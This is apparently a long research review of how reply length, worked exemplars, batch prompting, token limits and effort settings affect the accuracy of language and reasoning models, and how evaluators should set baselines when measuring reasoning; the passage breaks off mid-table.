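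Even across attempts at the same question, an early mistake may cause both a longer reply and a wrong answer, if the model keeps writing when its steps don't add up. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong answers from their reasoning models were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, and tried stopping replies that passed a certain length. This saved computation but brought a matching loss of accuracy, which suggests that some of the long attempts would have recovered. Very long reasoning may itself reduce accuracy, but comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers can't establish that.

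*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the length of each reply with the average length of the model's correct replies to the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that Qwen3 models solved more than 75% or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average correct length and lower for shorter and longer replies. Part of that peak comes from the method, because correct replies are bound to cluster around their own average. The results for easy and hard questions are more informative, since they suggest that changing the length of replies affects accuracy only on questions of medium difficulty for the model.

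### Long and short answers with the same plan

Wang and Reid went a step further by comparing replies that also took the same approach to the question. They did this for 25 models:

1. They collected many replies from a model to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. They paired a shorter reply with one at least 1.5 times as long.
3. An AI judge read each pair with the numbers hidden, and they kept the pairs that followed the same plan.
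4. They subtracted the accuracy of the shorter replies from that of the longer ones.

The model wrote both replies in each pair without a special prompt, and neither was rewritten. The table shows the difference in accuracy on MATH-500 in percentage points, first with the main judge and then with Claude Opus 4.8 as a check. A positive number means the longer replies were right more often.

| Models | Main judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
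|---|---|---|
| Small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For the other reasoning models, which included Qwen3, Magistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss, length made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B had shown a clear negative correlation between length and accuracy (−0.25) before the pairing, but it disappeared once the plan was the same. The result for models without reasoning training is less certain because it depends on the judge.

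Longer replies improved accuracy in two cases. DeepSeek's small models did better on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, and models without reasoning training did better on GSM8K, where Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points. The effect in DeepSeek's models seems specific to its versions, because models that other groups had trained from the same starting point with the same recipe didn't show it.

Wang and Reid then looked at what the longer replies contained that the shorter ones lacked. AI labellers sorted the extra text into ten kinds without being shown which replies were right. Restatement and elaboration were no more common when the longer reply won than when it lost. In the DeepSeek models, checking an answer and plugging it back into the problem were both more common when the longer reply won. Checking showed the same pattern in the other reasoning models. This is only a correlation, and the causation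 could partly run the other way, because a model that already has the right answer can more easily complete a successful check.

The near-zero result also doesn't show that length is irrelevant to accuracy. By keeping the plan the same, Wang and Reid excluded replies in which the model abandoned one approach and tried another, which is one way longer reasoning could help. Recent reasoning models also already solve most of MATH-500, so there was little room for improvement.

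### Rewriting solutions at greater length

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid changed the length of a solution directly. In one problem, someone has 6 toys, buys 8 more, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. The terse solution is three equations, and the verbose one spells out the same calculations in full sentences. The researchers hid the numbers in both versions, gave a model the question and one version, and let it complete the phrase "The answer is".

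Wang and Reid tested four models on eight benchmarks. When an AI judge decided whether the two versions had the same content, the verbose version did better in 20 of the 32 combinations, typically by 1 to 4 points. Many of these gains could be chance. Wang and Reid also count results from an automatic check of the calculations, which brings the total to 25, but this count is lenient because it includes any combination that shows a gain under either method. A few effects were much larger, including a 28-point gain for one model on joining last letters and a 21-point loss for another on coin flips.

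Hiding the numbers may have exaggerated the benefit. Without numbers, three equations convey almost nothing, whereas the sentences still describe someone buying toys and giving some away. When Wang and Reid hid the numbers more thoroughly on four arithmetic benchmarks, the typical advantage of the verbose version more than tripled. They see this as evidence that the structure of the prose matters more than its length, but they warn that such text is very unlike models' usual input.

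The models were also given solutions they would not have written that way. In a pilot, none of the 335 verbose rewrites began the way the model would have started. The gains of 1 to 4 points are therefore weaker evidence about default replies than the comparison of natural pairs, which found almost no effect for most reasoning models.

In a related test, replacing one correct step in the working for a question with a wrong one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. Mistakes in exemplars usually do much less harm, so models evidently rely far more on the working for the current question than on the working in exemplars.

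### What an exemplar can leave out

These results help explain how exemplars can shorten replies without lowering accuracy. A reply to the earlier question about a shop's pens might contain the following three lines, some of which matter more to accuracy than others.

| Line in the reply | What it does | Likely effect of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| We need to find how many pens the shop has now. | Restates the question | None |
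| 40 − 15 = 25 | Provides a number for the next step | More wrong answers |
| Check: 55 − 30 + 15 = 40, the number it started with. | Tests the result | A few more errors slip through |

The eight exemplars that Wei and colleagues wrote consist mostly of lines like the second, so a model that copies them still writes out its calculations. But it may stop checking its work, because the exemplars contain no checks. This could explain some of the accuracy lost when Munkhbat and colleagues used these exemplars, and some of the accuracy gained when Jin and colleagues added steps such as checking.

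A model may need very little text to reach the answer. Wang and Reid cut models' own solutions from about 300 words to about 27, keeping the same steps, and detected no loss of accuracy on 300 questions, though a sample that small could miss a loss of a few points. The models had also found the right steps while writing at full length, so the test doesn't show that they could have found them in 27 words. In Chain of Draft, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to write very short solutions from scratch, and they lost about four points of accuracy even with exemplars.

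Wang and Reid did not use exemplars in their comparison of natural pairs, so applying their result to exemplars is an inference. Researchers could test it directly by taking the replies that Sypherd and colleagues released and labeling the text that disappears when exemplars are added. They could then check whether that text is mostly restatement on GSM8K, where accuracy rose, and whether it includes more of the comparison between options on MMLU, where Llama's accuracy fell.

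For questions of fact, exemplars might do better to show relevant facts than steps. In one test by Gekhman and colleagues, a short list of recalled facts worked as well as the full reasoning. But the facts have to be true. On their 1,000 factual questions, the model was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts it recalled were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which could explain part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question.

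## Exemplars given to reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of thinking before they answer, so the usual worked exemplar of a few short sentences is very different in style from their own reasoning. Exemplars have mostly lowered these models' accuracy. One study reported large gains, but its models did so badly without exemplars that the exemplars probably fixed replies that had gone wrong. Developers now offer settings that control how much a model thinks, so exemplars matter less for controlling length.

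### DeepSeek's warning

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it warned that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without exemplars. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no figures for this. Its main results table includes one few-shot score, 92.2 on the reading test DROP with three exemplars, but no zero-shot score to compare it with.

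### Large gains on smaller versions of R1

Two months later, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested five smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 (trained on R1's outputs), four based on Qwen models and one on Llama, and two reasoning models from other developers. Each model answered six sets of maths questions given the question alone, with "Let's think step by step" added, and with five worked exemplars added. Accuracy was higher than with the question alone in 72% of cases.

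Exemplars also changed the length of the models' thinking. On MATH, it varied widely when the models saw only the question, and many replies contained fewer than 30 thinking tokens. With exemplars, correct replies clustered around 100, which Ge and colleagues attribute to imitation.

They also counted reflections, the points where a model writes a word such as "Wait" and then checks or reconsiders its reasoning. On AIME 2024, the 32B model averaged 414.2 reflections per question without exemplars and 2.6 with five. Its accuracy was 10.0% without exemplars, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five. One exemplar gave the best or joint best score for all four Qwen-based models, but AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. The 32B model got 17 right with one exemplar and 13 with five, a difference that could easily be chance.

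Ge and colleagues concluded that the models overthink, writing much more reasoning than a problem needs. They believed that training had made the models too sensitive to words like "Wait", and that exemplars corrected this.

### Baselines far below DeepSeek's scores

The models' starting scores cast doubt on that conclusion. The table compares these scores, in percent, with those DeepSeek published for the same models on AIME 2024.

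| Model | DeepSeek's score | Question only | Zero-shot CoT | Five exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based 1.5B | 28.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-based 7B | 55.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Llama-based 8B | 50.4 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-based 14B | 69.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-based 32B | 72.6 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

The 32B model solved only 3 of the 30 problems when given only the question, although DeepSeek's score implies that it can solve about 22. Even with exemplars, no model reached the score DeepSeek obtained. The exemplars therefore restored part of an ability that the test conditions had suppressed.

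Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, was probably one cause. Pipis, Garg and colleagues found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) that these models often get stuck repeating themselves when decoded this way. They counted a reply as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive items of text) appeared at least 20 times. On AIME problems at low temperature, meaning little or no randomness, the distilled 1.5B model looped in 76% of its replies and the 32B model in 37%. Most developers of reasoning models recommend a higher temperature for this reason.

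The reflection counts also point to loops. Ge and colleagues let replies to AIME questions run to 32,768 tokens, and the 1.5B model averaged 838.2 reflections per question. Even if every reply had reached the limit, the model would have written a reflection every 39 tokens on average, which leaves little room for mathematics in between.

Looping can't explain the whole deficit, because most of the 32B model's replies did not loop in the tests by Pipis and colleagues. In a separate check of decoding settings, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the distilled 32B model scored 50% with greedy decoding and 70% to 80% at a temperature of 0.7. Greedy decoding clearly lowered the score, but 50% is still far above 10%.

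The prompt format may explain much of the remaining gap. Ge and colleagues prompted the Qwen-based models with "Question:", the problem and then "Answer:", without the chat template that normally triggers thinking in such models. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that swapping one reasoning template for another made little difference to a similar 7B model, and suggests that having a template matters more than which one is used. Without a template, ending the prompt with "Answer:" encourages the model to answer immediately, which would explain the many MATH replies with fewer than 30 tokens of thinking.

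The Llama-based model's results support this explanation. Its prompts used "User:" and "Assistant:", which look more like a conversation. It had the highest baseline of the five on AIME 2024, with only 59.9 reflections per question. Exemplars lowered its accuracy on four of the six tests, including from 78.2% to 69.1% on GSM8K. Its base model also differs from the others', so the template may not be the only reason. But this model's baseline had not collapsed, and exemplars produced their largest gains where that had happened.

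On the easier tests, short token limits may have made the problem worse. Ge and colleagues stopped replies to GSM8K questions after 2,048 tokens. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) found that even a limit of 4,096 tokens substantially lowered the accuracy of R1's distilled models, and raised the limit to 16,000. In Ge and colleagues' test, the 1.5B model scored 5.7% on GSM8K without exemplars and 31.3% with them, perhaps because imitating short solutions let it finish within the limit.

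Reducing reflections was not enough to restore accuracy. The step-by-step instruction cut the 32B model's reflections on AIME 2024 from 414.2 to 7.8, almost as much as the exemplars did, but accuracy rose only to 13.3%. The exemplars must have supplied something else, possibly a pattern for starting and finishing a full solution. They probably made the replies better than the question-only ones, but this is weak evidence that they improve the reasoning of a model running normally.

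### How imperfect imitation causes loops

Distillation may make looping more likely. Pipis and colleagues found that at low temperature, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its replies, while QwQ-32B, which produced its training data, looped in 4%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher.

They explain this with a simple model of a choice between restating a known fact and taking a new step. Suppose the teacher restates the fact with probability p and takes the correct new step with probability 1 − p. If the student can't tell the correct step from n − 1 other plausible ones, training leads it to divide the probability equally, so each possible step gets

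(1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the correct step 70% of the time. The student gives each of the five steps a probability of 14% and the restatement 30%. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement each time the same choice comes up.

A higher temperature gives the student a chance to take a different step but doesn't teach it which step is correct, so replies stay longer than they need to be. This account also limits what can be inferred about R1 from the gains on distilled models, since larger models and teachers loop less.

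### Exemplars written by R1

Ordinary exemplars might hurt a reasoning model because their solutions are worse than its own. Chat models had gained little from solutions written by R1, but the style of those solutions should match the training data of a model trained on R1's outputs. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested the distilled 7B and 32B models and three Qwen3 models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, they took the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and used R1's solutions as exemplars.

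Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and fell further with more exemplars. On AIME 2025, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, one exemplar lowered it by 1% to 5%, and three by 4% to 8%. The distilled 7B and 32B models had gained from exemplars in the study by Ge and colleagues, so their losses here fit the idea that the earlier gains depended on weak baselines. The exemplars were also much longer this time, which may have lowered accuracy further.

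Wang and colleagues think that models treat a similar exemplar as the same problem and copy its steps, or fail to transfer the useful part of its method. Their illustration of copying is unconvincing. The test problem asks for eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. After seeing an exemplar that split the same digits into two groups, the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must both add up to 18. This conclusion is correct, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a mistake. The eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 forces the two sums to be equal. If the model failed on this problem, the error was elsewhere in its solution.

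A second experiment gives better evidence of interference. The model wrote its reasoning with one exemplar in the prompt, and the researchers removed the exemplar before the model wrote its answer. Accuracy was higher than when the exemplar stayed in the prompt, but lower than when there was no exemplar at all. Exemplars therefore seem to interfere with both the reasoning and the final answer.

Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model turn exemplars into advice. The model compared the solved problem with the new one, noted which techniques carried over, and solved the new problem without seeing the old solution. Combined with a step in which the model revised its reasoning, this raised the distilled 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 12 points over answering directly. The procedure takes several rounds of generation, so the gain doesn't show that exemplars are worth adding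 to an ordinary prompt.

### Football with altered rules

In *Absurd World* (May 2026), Albright, Muktadir and colleagues tested 14 models on very easy questions about a penalty shoot-out. Each model read a short commentary and identified the winner. Some versions changed the rules, for example by awarding a point for each miss or making the lowest score win.

The models averaged 94.6% without exemplars and 81.8% with three solved examples. The drop was almost as large under normal football rules, from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the unusual rules did not cause most of it.

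The comparison is not entirely fair, because Albright and colleagues drew the few-shot questions from the half that models had found hardest without exemplars. Even if all the mistakes models made without exemplars had fallen in that half, their accuracy on it would have been about 89%, so harder questions can explain at most about 5 of the 13 points lost.

Only two of the 14 models were reasoning models, and both answered every question correctly without exemplars. With exemplars, a May 2025 version of R1 got 645 of 700 right and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra got 679. Question difficulty can't explain this drop. The result modestly supports DeepSeek's warning, but the task was so easy that the models had no room to improve.

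Some of the lost answers may have been correct but hard for the grading program to read. Gemma 2 27B, a chat model, fell from 48% to 7% under the rule that rewards misses. There were only three possible results (a win for either side or a draw), so random guesses should have scored much higher than 7%. Albright and colleagues suggest that the models were unfamiliar with this style of few-shot prompt, but did not test this.

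### Several questions in one prompt

Reasoning models also think less about each question when they answer several at once. In *Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025), Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues tested this method, batch prompting, on R1 and OpenAI's o1. They used 100 questions from each of 13 benchmarks and no exemplars. The table gives thinking tokens per question and accuracy in percent, averaged over all tasks.

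| Questions per prompt | o1, tokens | o1, accuracy | R1, tokens | R1, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,926 | 75.0 | 2,973 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 1,272 | 75.5 | 1,261 | 77.3 |
| 10 | 963 | 76.3 | 945 | 78.0 |
| 15 | 731 | 77.1 | 689 | 79.4 |

Both models used about three-quarters fewer thinking tokens. On GSM8K, for example, R1's thinking fell from 1,778 tokens to 432, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 96%.

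The gains in accuracy are less certain. More than a third of R1's average gain comes from one benchmark, SciTab, where its score rises from 71% to 97% while o1's barely changes. R1 also scores 42% on problems from MATH-500, where DeepSeek reports 97.3%, so some columns in R1's results may be mislabelled. o1's two-point gain is small enough to be chance.

Some of the gain may also come from more replies finishing within the token budget. Srivastava and colleagues describe cases in which a model reached the right answer but kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens, without giving a final answer. They marked these replies wrong. Batch prompting can prevent such failures without making the model any better at solving the problem.

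Srivastava and colleagues offer several explanations for the shorter thinking. A model may shorten its thinking because it has many answers to write, or because the other questions signal that none of them needs exhaustive treatment. It may also write a brief first answer and then imitate it, so that the early answers work like exemplars the model wrote itself. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. All the questions in a prompt came from the same benchmark, so results might differ for a mixed set.

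### Losing a correct answer by thinking on

Extra thinking can waste tokens without affecting the answer, or it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call these verbose and harmful overthinking. To tell them apart, they looked for the first point in the reasoning at which the model could give the right answer:

1. They split a finished piece of reasoning into steps at its line breaks.
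2. After each step, they added a sentence that made the model answer immediately.
3. They compared these early answers with the model's final one.

Most of their tests involved images, but they also gave text questions to Qwen3 and InternS1. The table shows accuracy in percent when the models answered without reasoning, when they reasoned to the end, and when the researchers stopped them at the first correct answer.

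| Test | Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Qwen3 | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| GPQA | InternS1 | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
| AIME 2025 | InternS1 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 |

Nobody could use this stopping rule in practice, since it requires the answer key. It also overstates how often the models had solved the problem. Qwen3's reasoning on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, and a model that switches among four options for that long may reach the right one by luck. Caldarella and colleagues found more harmful overthinking on free-form image questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), which suggests that luck is not the whole explanation. A model can still mention the right number on the way to a solution without good reason to prefer it.

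Stopping early without the answer key did not help. On the image tests, ending the reasoning once the model had given the same answer at two consecutive steps cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the share of questions with harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. A prompt that shortens thinking may likewise save tokens without stopping a model from abandoning correct answers, so the fall in reflections that Ge and colleagues measured doesn't show that exemplars prevented harmful overthinking.

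### Effort settings and current advice on exemplars

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) that R1, like Qwen3-8B, had difficulty keeping to token budgets stated in the prompt. Enforcing a limit from outside the model reduced computation with little loss of accuracy. When Srivastava and colleagues told models to use no more than 100 tokens for thinking, the models either did not follow the instruction or became less accurate.

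Developers have moved this control out of the prompt text and into settings:

| Model | How users control thinking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Six effort levels: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max |
| GPT-6 Astra | Five effort levels, from low to max |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Adaptive thinking, on by default |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | A token budget for thinking, which users can set to zero |

In its guide to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells developers to choose the effort level deliberately. Some of its later models don't allow users to switch reasoning off. OpenAI lists "none" as an option for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the lowest level for GPT-6 Astra is "low", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did allow users to switch reasoning off, and *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) set the model's reasoning budget to zero so that its reasoning would appear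 in its ordinary output, where the researchers could analyse it.

OpenAI's advice allows exemplars but doesn't start with them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends beginning with the smallest prompt that works, then adjusting effort, verbosity and output format while checking the results on representative test cases. *Appendix 01*, a third-party summary of OpenAI's guidance, recommends trying reasoning models without exemplars first and describes telling these models to "think step by step" as unnecessary or harmful. But OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide lists examples of correct responses as something developers can include in a model's instructions.

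Anthropic recommends exemplars more strongly. According to its *Prompting best practices*, they are among the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output, and a few good ones improve accuracy and consistency. Anthropic recommends exemplars that are close to the real task but varied enough that Claude doesn't pick up accidental patterns. The version of the guide covering Claude Fable 5.2 still includes them among its general techniques.

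In October 2025, Anthropic told users that exemplars also work well with extended thinking, its name for Claude's separate reasoning, and that Claude would follow the reasoning patterns in them. It added that users might get better results by letting Claude think in its own way. This is milder than DeepSeek's warning, but both concern the risk that a user's exemplar may be worse than the model's own approach.

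Claude Sonnet 5 gives users less direct control. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* explains that the model no longer has the manual setting for extended thinking and doesn't accept sampling parameters such as temperature. Users therefore can't select greedy decoding, which made R1's distilled models loop. They can still add exemplars, but none of the experiments above varied exemplars and effort settings together, so it is unclear how much exemplars shorten thinking at a given effort level.

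## What a benchmark score shows when the model reasons by default

Aligned models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so their score on prompts that contain only the question no longer shows what they can do without it. The score also depends on the rest of the prompt, the token limit and the program that extracts the answer from the output. Evaluators need separate tests for a model's usual behaviour, its best performance and its performance without written reasoning.

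### A baseline that already includes reasoning

To measure how much reasoning helps, researchers subtract a model's accuracy without reasoning from its accuracy with it. If they use a question-only prompt as the baseline and the model reasons anyway, most of the gain disappears. ChatGPT's GSM8K scores from April 2023 give very different results for the two baselines:

- CoT instruction minus answering at once: 74.4 − 44.0 = 30.4 points
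- CoT instruction minus question only: 74.4 − 75.8 = −1.4 points

ChatGPT reasoned under both prompts, so the −1.4 difference between them doesn't show whether reasoning helps it with word problems.

In the token study by Sypherd and colleagues, telling Qwen2.5 32B to reason step by step raised its GSM8K score by 0.7 points over asking the question alone. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, chain-of-thought prompting raised GSM8K accuracy by as much as 66.9 points over a baseline prompt that told models to answer immediately. The studies used different models, but the choice of baseline probably explains most of the gap.

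The bare question is still a reasonable baseline for tasks on which a model doesn't reason by default, such as joining last letters for ChatGPT. A varied benchmark such as BBH probably includes tasks of both kinds, so the gap between its question-only and CoT scores partly reflects how often the model reasons unprompted.

### Several scores for one model

The table collects GSM8K scores for Llama 3.1 8B from three of the studies described earlier.

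| Study | Prompt | How the researchers found the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushkin and colleagues | One worked exemplar | Program looked for "####" and a number | 10.6% |
| Sypherd and colleagues | Zero-shot CoT | Program searched the free-form reply | 75.5% |
| Sypherd and colleagues | Question only | Program searched the free-form reply | 77.3% |
| Pushkin and colleagues | One worked exemplar | Model restated its answer as a number | 78.0% |
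| Sypherd and colleagues | Eight worked exemplars | Program searched the free-form reply | 83.4% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Instruction to reason and box the answer | Program read the box | About 86% |

The 10.6% and the 78.0% come from the same replies.

The prompt can also change how far apart two models seem to be. In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) gave models 150 graph-colouring problems, which ask for the fewest colours needed so that no two connected points share a colour. The table shows the percentage of these problems that each of two models solved optimally.

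| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer-only exemplar | 42.0 | 9.3 | 32.7 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 60.7 | 38.7 | 22.0 |
| One worked exemplar | 60.0 | 52.0 | 8.0 |

A token limit can hide a model's ability completely. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3 models an object's starting orientation and a list of rotations, and asked which of 60 orientations the object ended in. With four rotations and up to 2,048 tokens of thinking, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time. It scored at most 3% without thinking, and thinking began to help only when the limit reached 512 tokens. An evaluator who set the limit at 256 would conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

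Developers don't all use the same number of exemplars either. On GSM8K, Qwen's developers gave their base models four, and Tülu 3's developers gave an aligned model eight. DeepSeek advises against using any with R1. If a developer tests a base model with eight exemplars and its chat version with none, the difference between their scores reflects both training and prompting.

Changing the prompt can reverse the apparent effect of training. For example, the base version of PaLM-2 Large scored lower than the instruction-tuned version on GSM8K, but scored higher once its prompt included "Let's think step by step".

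### Making a model answer at once

To measure what a model can do without written reasoning, researchers have to stop it from reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt combined three methods:

1. Ten exemplars appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, each with a problem and a bare answer.
2. An instruction told the model to give only the number, with no explanation or reasoning.
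3. The model's reply already began with "Answer:", so the model had to continue from there. This technique is called pre-filling.

Some developers don't allow pre-filling, so for their models Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message instead.

Without written reasoning, GPT-3.5 scored 10.9% on the 907 competition problems, GPT-4.1 20.2%, GPT-5.2 27.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 45.2% and Gemini 3 Pro about 47%. Newer models tend to do better even when they can't write out their reasoning.

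Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, switched off reasoning in the settings of 13 models and tested them with the same instruction, ten exemplars and, where possible, a pre-filled reply. One test used Greenblatt's recipe for generating arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, so its results are easy to compare with Greenblatt's. The table shows accuracy in percent, with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler before the answer.

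| Model | Greenblatt, no filler | Baherwani and colleagues, no filler | Greenblatt, filler | Baherwani and colleagues, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 31.5 | 42.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.7 |

The two studies' scores differ by at most two points for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and by about five points for Qwen3-235B, possibly because the studies used different versions of that model. These scores agree much more closely than those for Llama on GSM8K, probably because both studies used the same published prompt and the answers were bare numbers.

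He and colleagues used software to force immediate answers. They let a reasoning model finish thinking, then replaced its thoughts with meaningless text of the same length. They closed the thinking section, prevented the model from reopening it, and supplied the words "Final Answer:" with an open box. On MATH-500, three distilled versions of R1 and Qwen3-32B scored between 13% and 33% this way, a loss of 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025.

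### Replies that contain reasoning anyway

Models don't always comply when a prompt tells them to answer at once. When Baherwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 write the filler numbers themselves, the models wrote out reasoning in roughly 60% and 90% of their replies, respectively. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* found that Phi-4-reasoning still averaged about 1,014 tokens on basic maths under a constraint. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, by Sprague and colleagues, recorded where the answer appeared in each reply to check that its direct-answer prompts produced it early.

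Researchers then have to decide how to score the replies that contain reasoning. Discarding them inflates accuracy if the model reasons mostly on hard problems. Suppose a test has 500 easy and 500 hard problems, and a model answering without reasoning would get 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones right, or 50% overall. If it reasons on 100 easy and 400 hard problems, discarding those replies leaves 400 easy and 100 hard problems, and the same accuracy rates give a score of 68%.

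| Problems | Answered at once | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 320 |
| Hard | 100 | 20 |
| All | 500 | 340 |

If the researchers discard the other 500 replies, the model scores 340 out of 500, or 68%. If they mark those replies wrong, it scores 340 out of 1,000, or 34%. The true accuracy is 50%, so both figures are wrong, though 34% is a lower limit.

Baherwani and colleagues saw this inflation with Opus 4.5 on the arithmetic problems. In one setting, the model reasoned in 61.1% of its replies, and 67.4% of the replies without reasoning were correct. In two other settings, it reasoned in 0.3% of its replies or fewer, and accuracy was 57.0% and 58.3%.

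The companies' interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't let researchers pre-fill replies. Filler appeared to raise Opus 4.6's score from 61.7% to 91.7%. But the model reasoned in about nine-tenths of its replies when it wrote the filler, so the higher score probably comes from a small and unusually easy set of problems. Users also can't switch off reasoning in some newer models, which makes this kind of test harder for outsiders to run.

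Gemini 3 Pro is one such model. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports a test in which Greenblatt pre-filled the model's reply and counted any reply containing reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt also used 20 exemplars instead of 10, because exemplars greatly reduced how often Gemini models reasoned. Each question combined two or three facts, as in "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" With filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions correctly.

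These scores could be too low, because the setup is unlike anything the model normally sees. There is also a small chance they are too high, because the company that relays requests to the model might sometimes fail to return its reasoning.

Marking such replies wrong can also make a change in compliance look like a change in ability. In Greenblatt's earlier arithmetic test, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 21 points, while repeating the problem ten times raised it by 15. Greenblatt reports that Gemini models return reasoning much more often with some amounts of filler or repetition. Filler may therefore have lowered the score by making the model reason more often, rather than by making it worse at arithmetic.

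### What answering at once measures

A model that answers immediately may have worked out the answer internally or memorised it. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of problems from MATH and past competitions right without reasoning, and that whether it got a problem right was unrelated to the problem's difficulty. That is a strong sign of memorisation, so Greenblatt assembled the new collection of 907 problems. About two-thirds come from an easy middle-school competition, and most of the rest from fairly obscure Hungarian contests.

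He et al. interpret the 13% to 33% that remained on MATH-500 without thinking as the share of problems the models can solve in a single pass, but the models may have memorised some of those answers. Memorisation probably didn't help Qwen3-32B on AIME, where the model scored 0% with an empty thinking section.

The rotation puzzles are a cleaner test because the researchers generated them at random. They also suit the theory behind *Ceiling of a Task*. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out before it produces a token. It can take more steps only by writing tokens and reading them back. In small models trained to answer a similar puzzle without a chain of thought, two layers could track about 8 steps, four layers about 30, and eight about 110.

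Even without written reasoning, a model's score depends on the prompt. Repeating the competition problem five times raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.2%, about as much as filler did. When Greenblatt announced filler in the instructions but left it out, accuracy was 45.8%, so the gain came from the extra text rather than the prompt's description of it.

Exemplars can change a score far more. On multiplication of four-digit numbers, Baherwani and colleagues measured Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at 0.0% without exemplars and 90.6% with ten. The model can't have learned long multiplication from ten examples that gave only the answers, so the exemplars must have made it use an ability it already had. They probably kept its replies short, since certain kinds of filler made it write at length again, and accuracy fell back to almost zero.

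The same model scored 99.3% on the same problems when the researchers used it through an outside company instead of running it themselves. They attribute the difference to how each host runs the model, but do not identify which setting is responsible.

### What evaluators should record

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities want to know the most a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. AISI's researchers choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, and try every prompting technique that might improve performance, including chain of thought. They look for and fix serious failures in the test, and report both positive and negative results in a consistent format. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

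METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, released early guidelines with a similar aim. They cover how to approximate an AI agent's full potential and how to check that a test is valid. *The Elicitation Game* explains that this effort is necessary because people have sometimes discovered what a model could do long after its release.

A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. If a model solves a problem it has not memorised, it has the ability, whatever the prompt. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it answered too early, ran out of tokens or wrote its answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Six entries would let a reader check most of these possibilities.

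| What to record | Why it matters |
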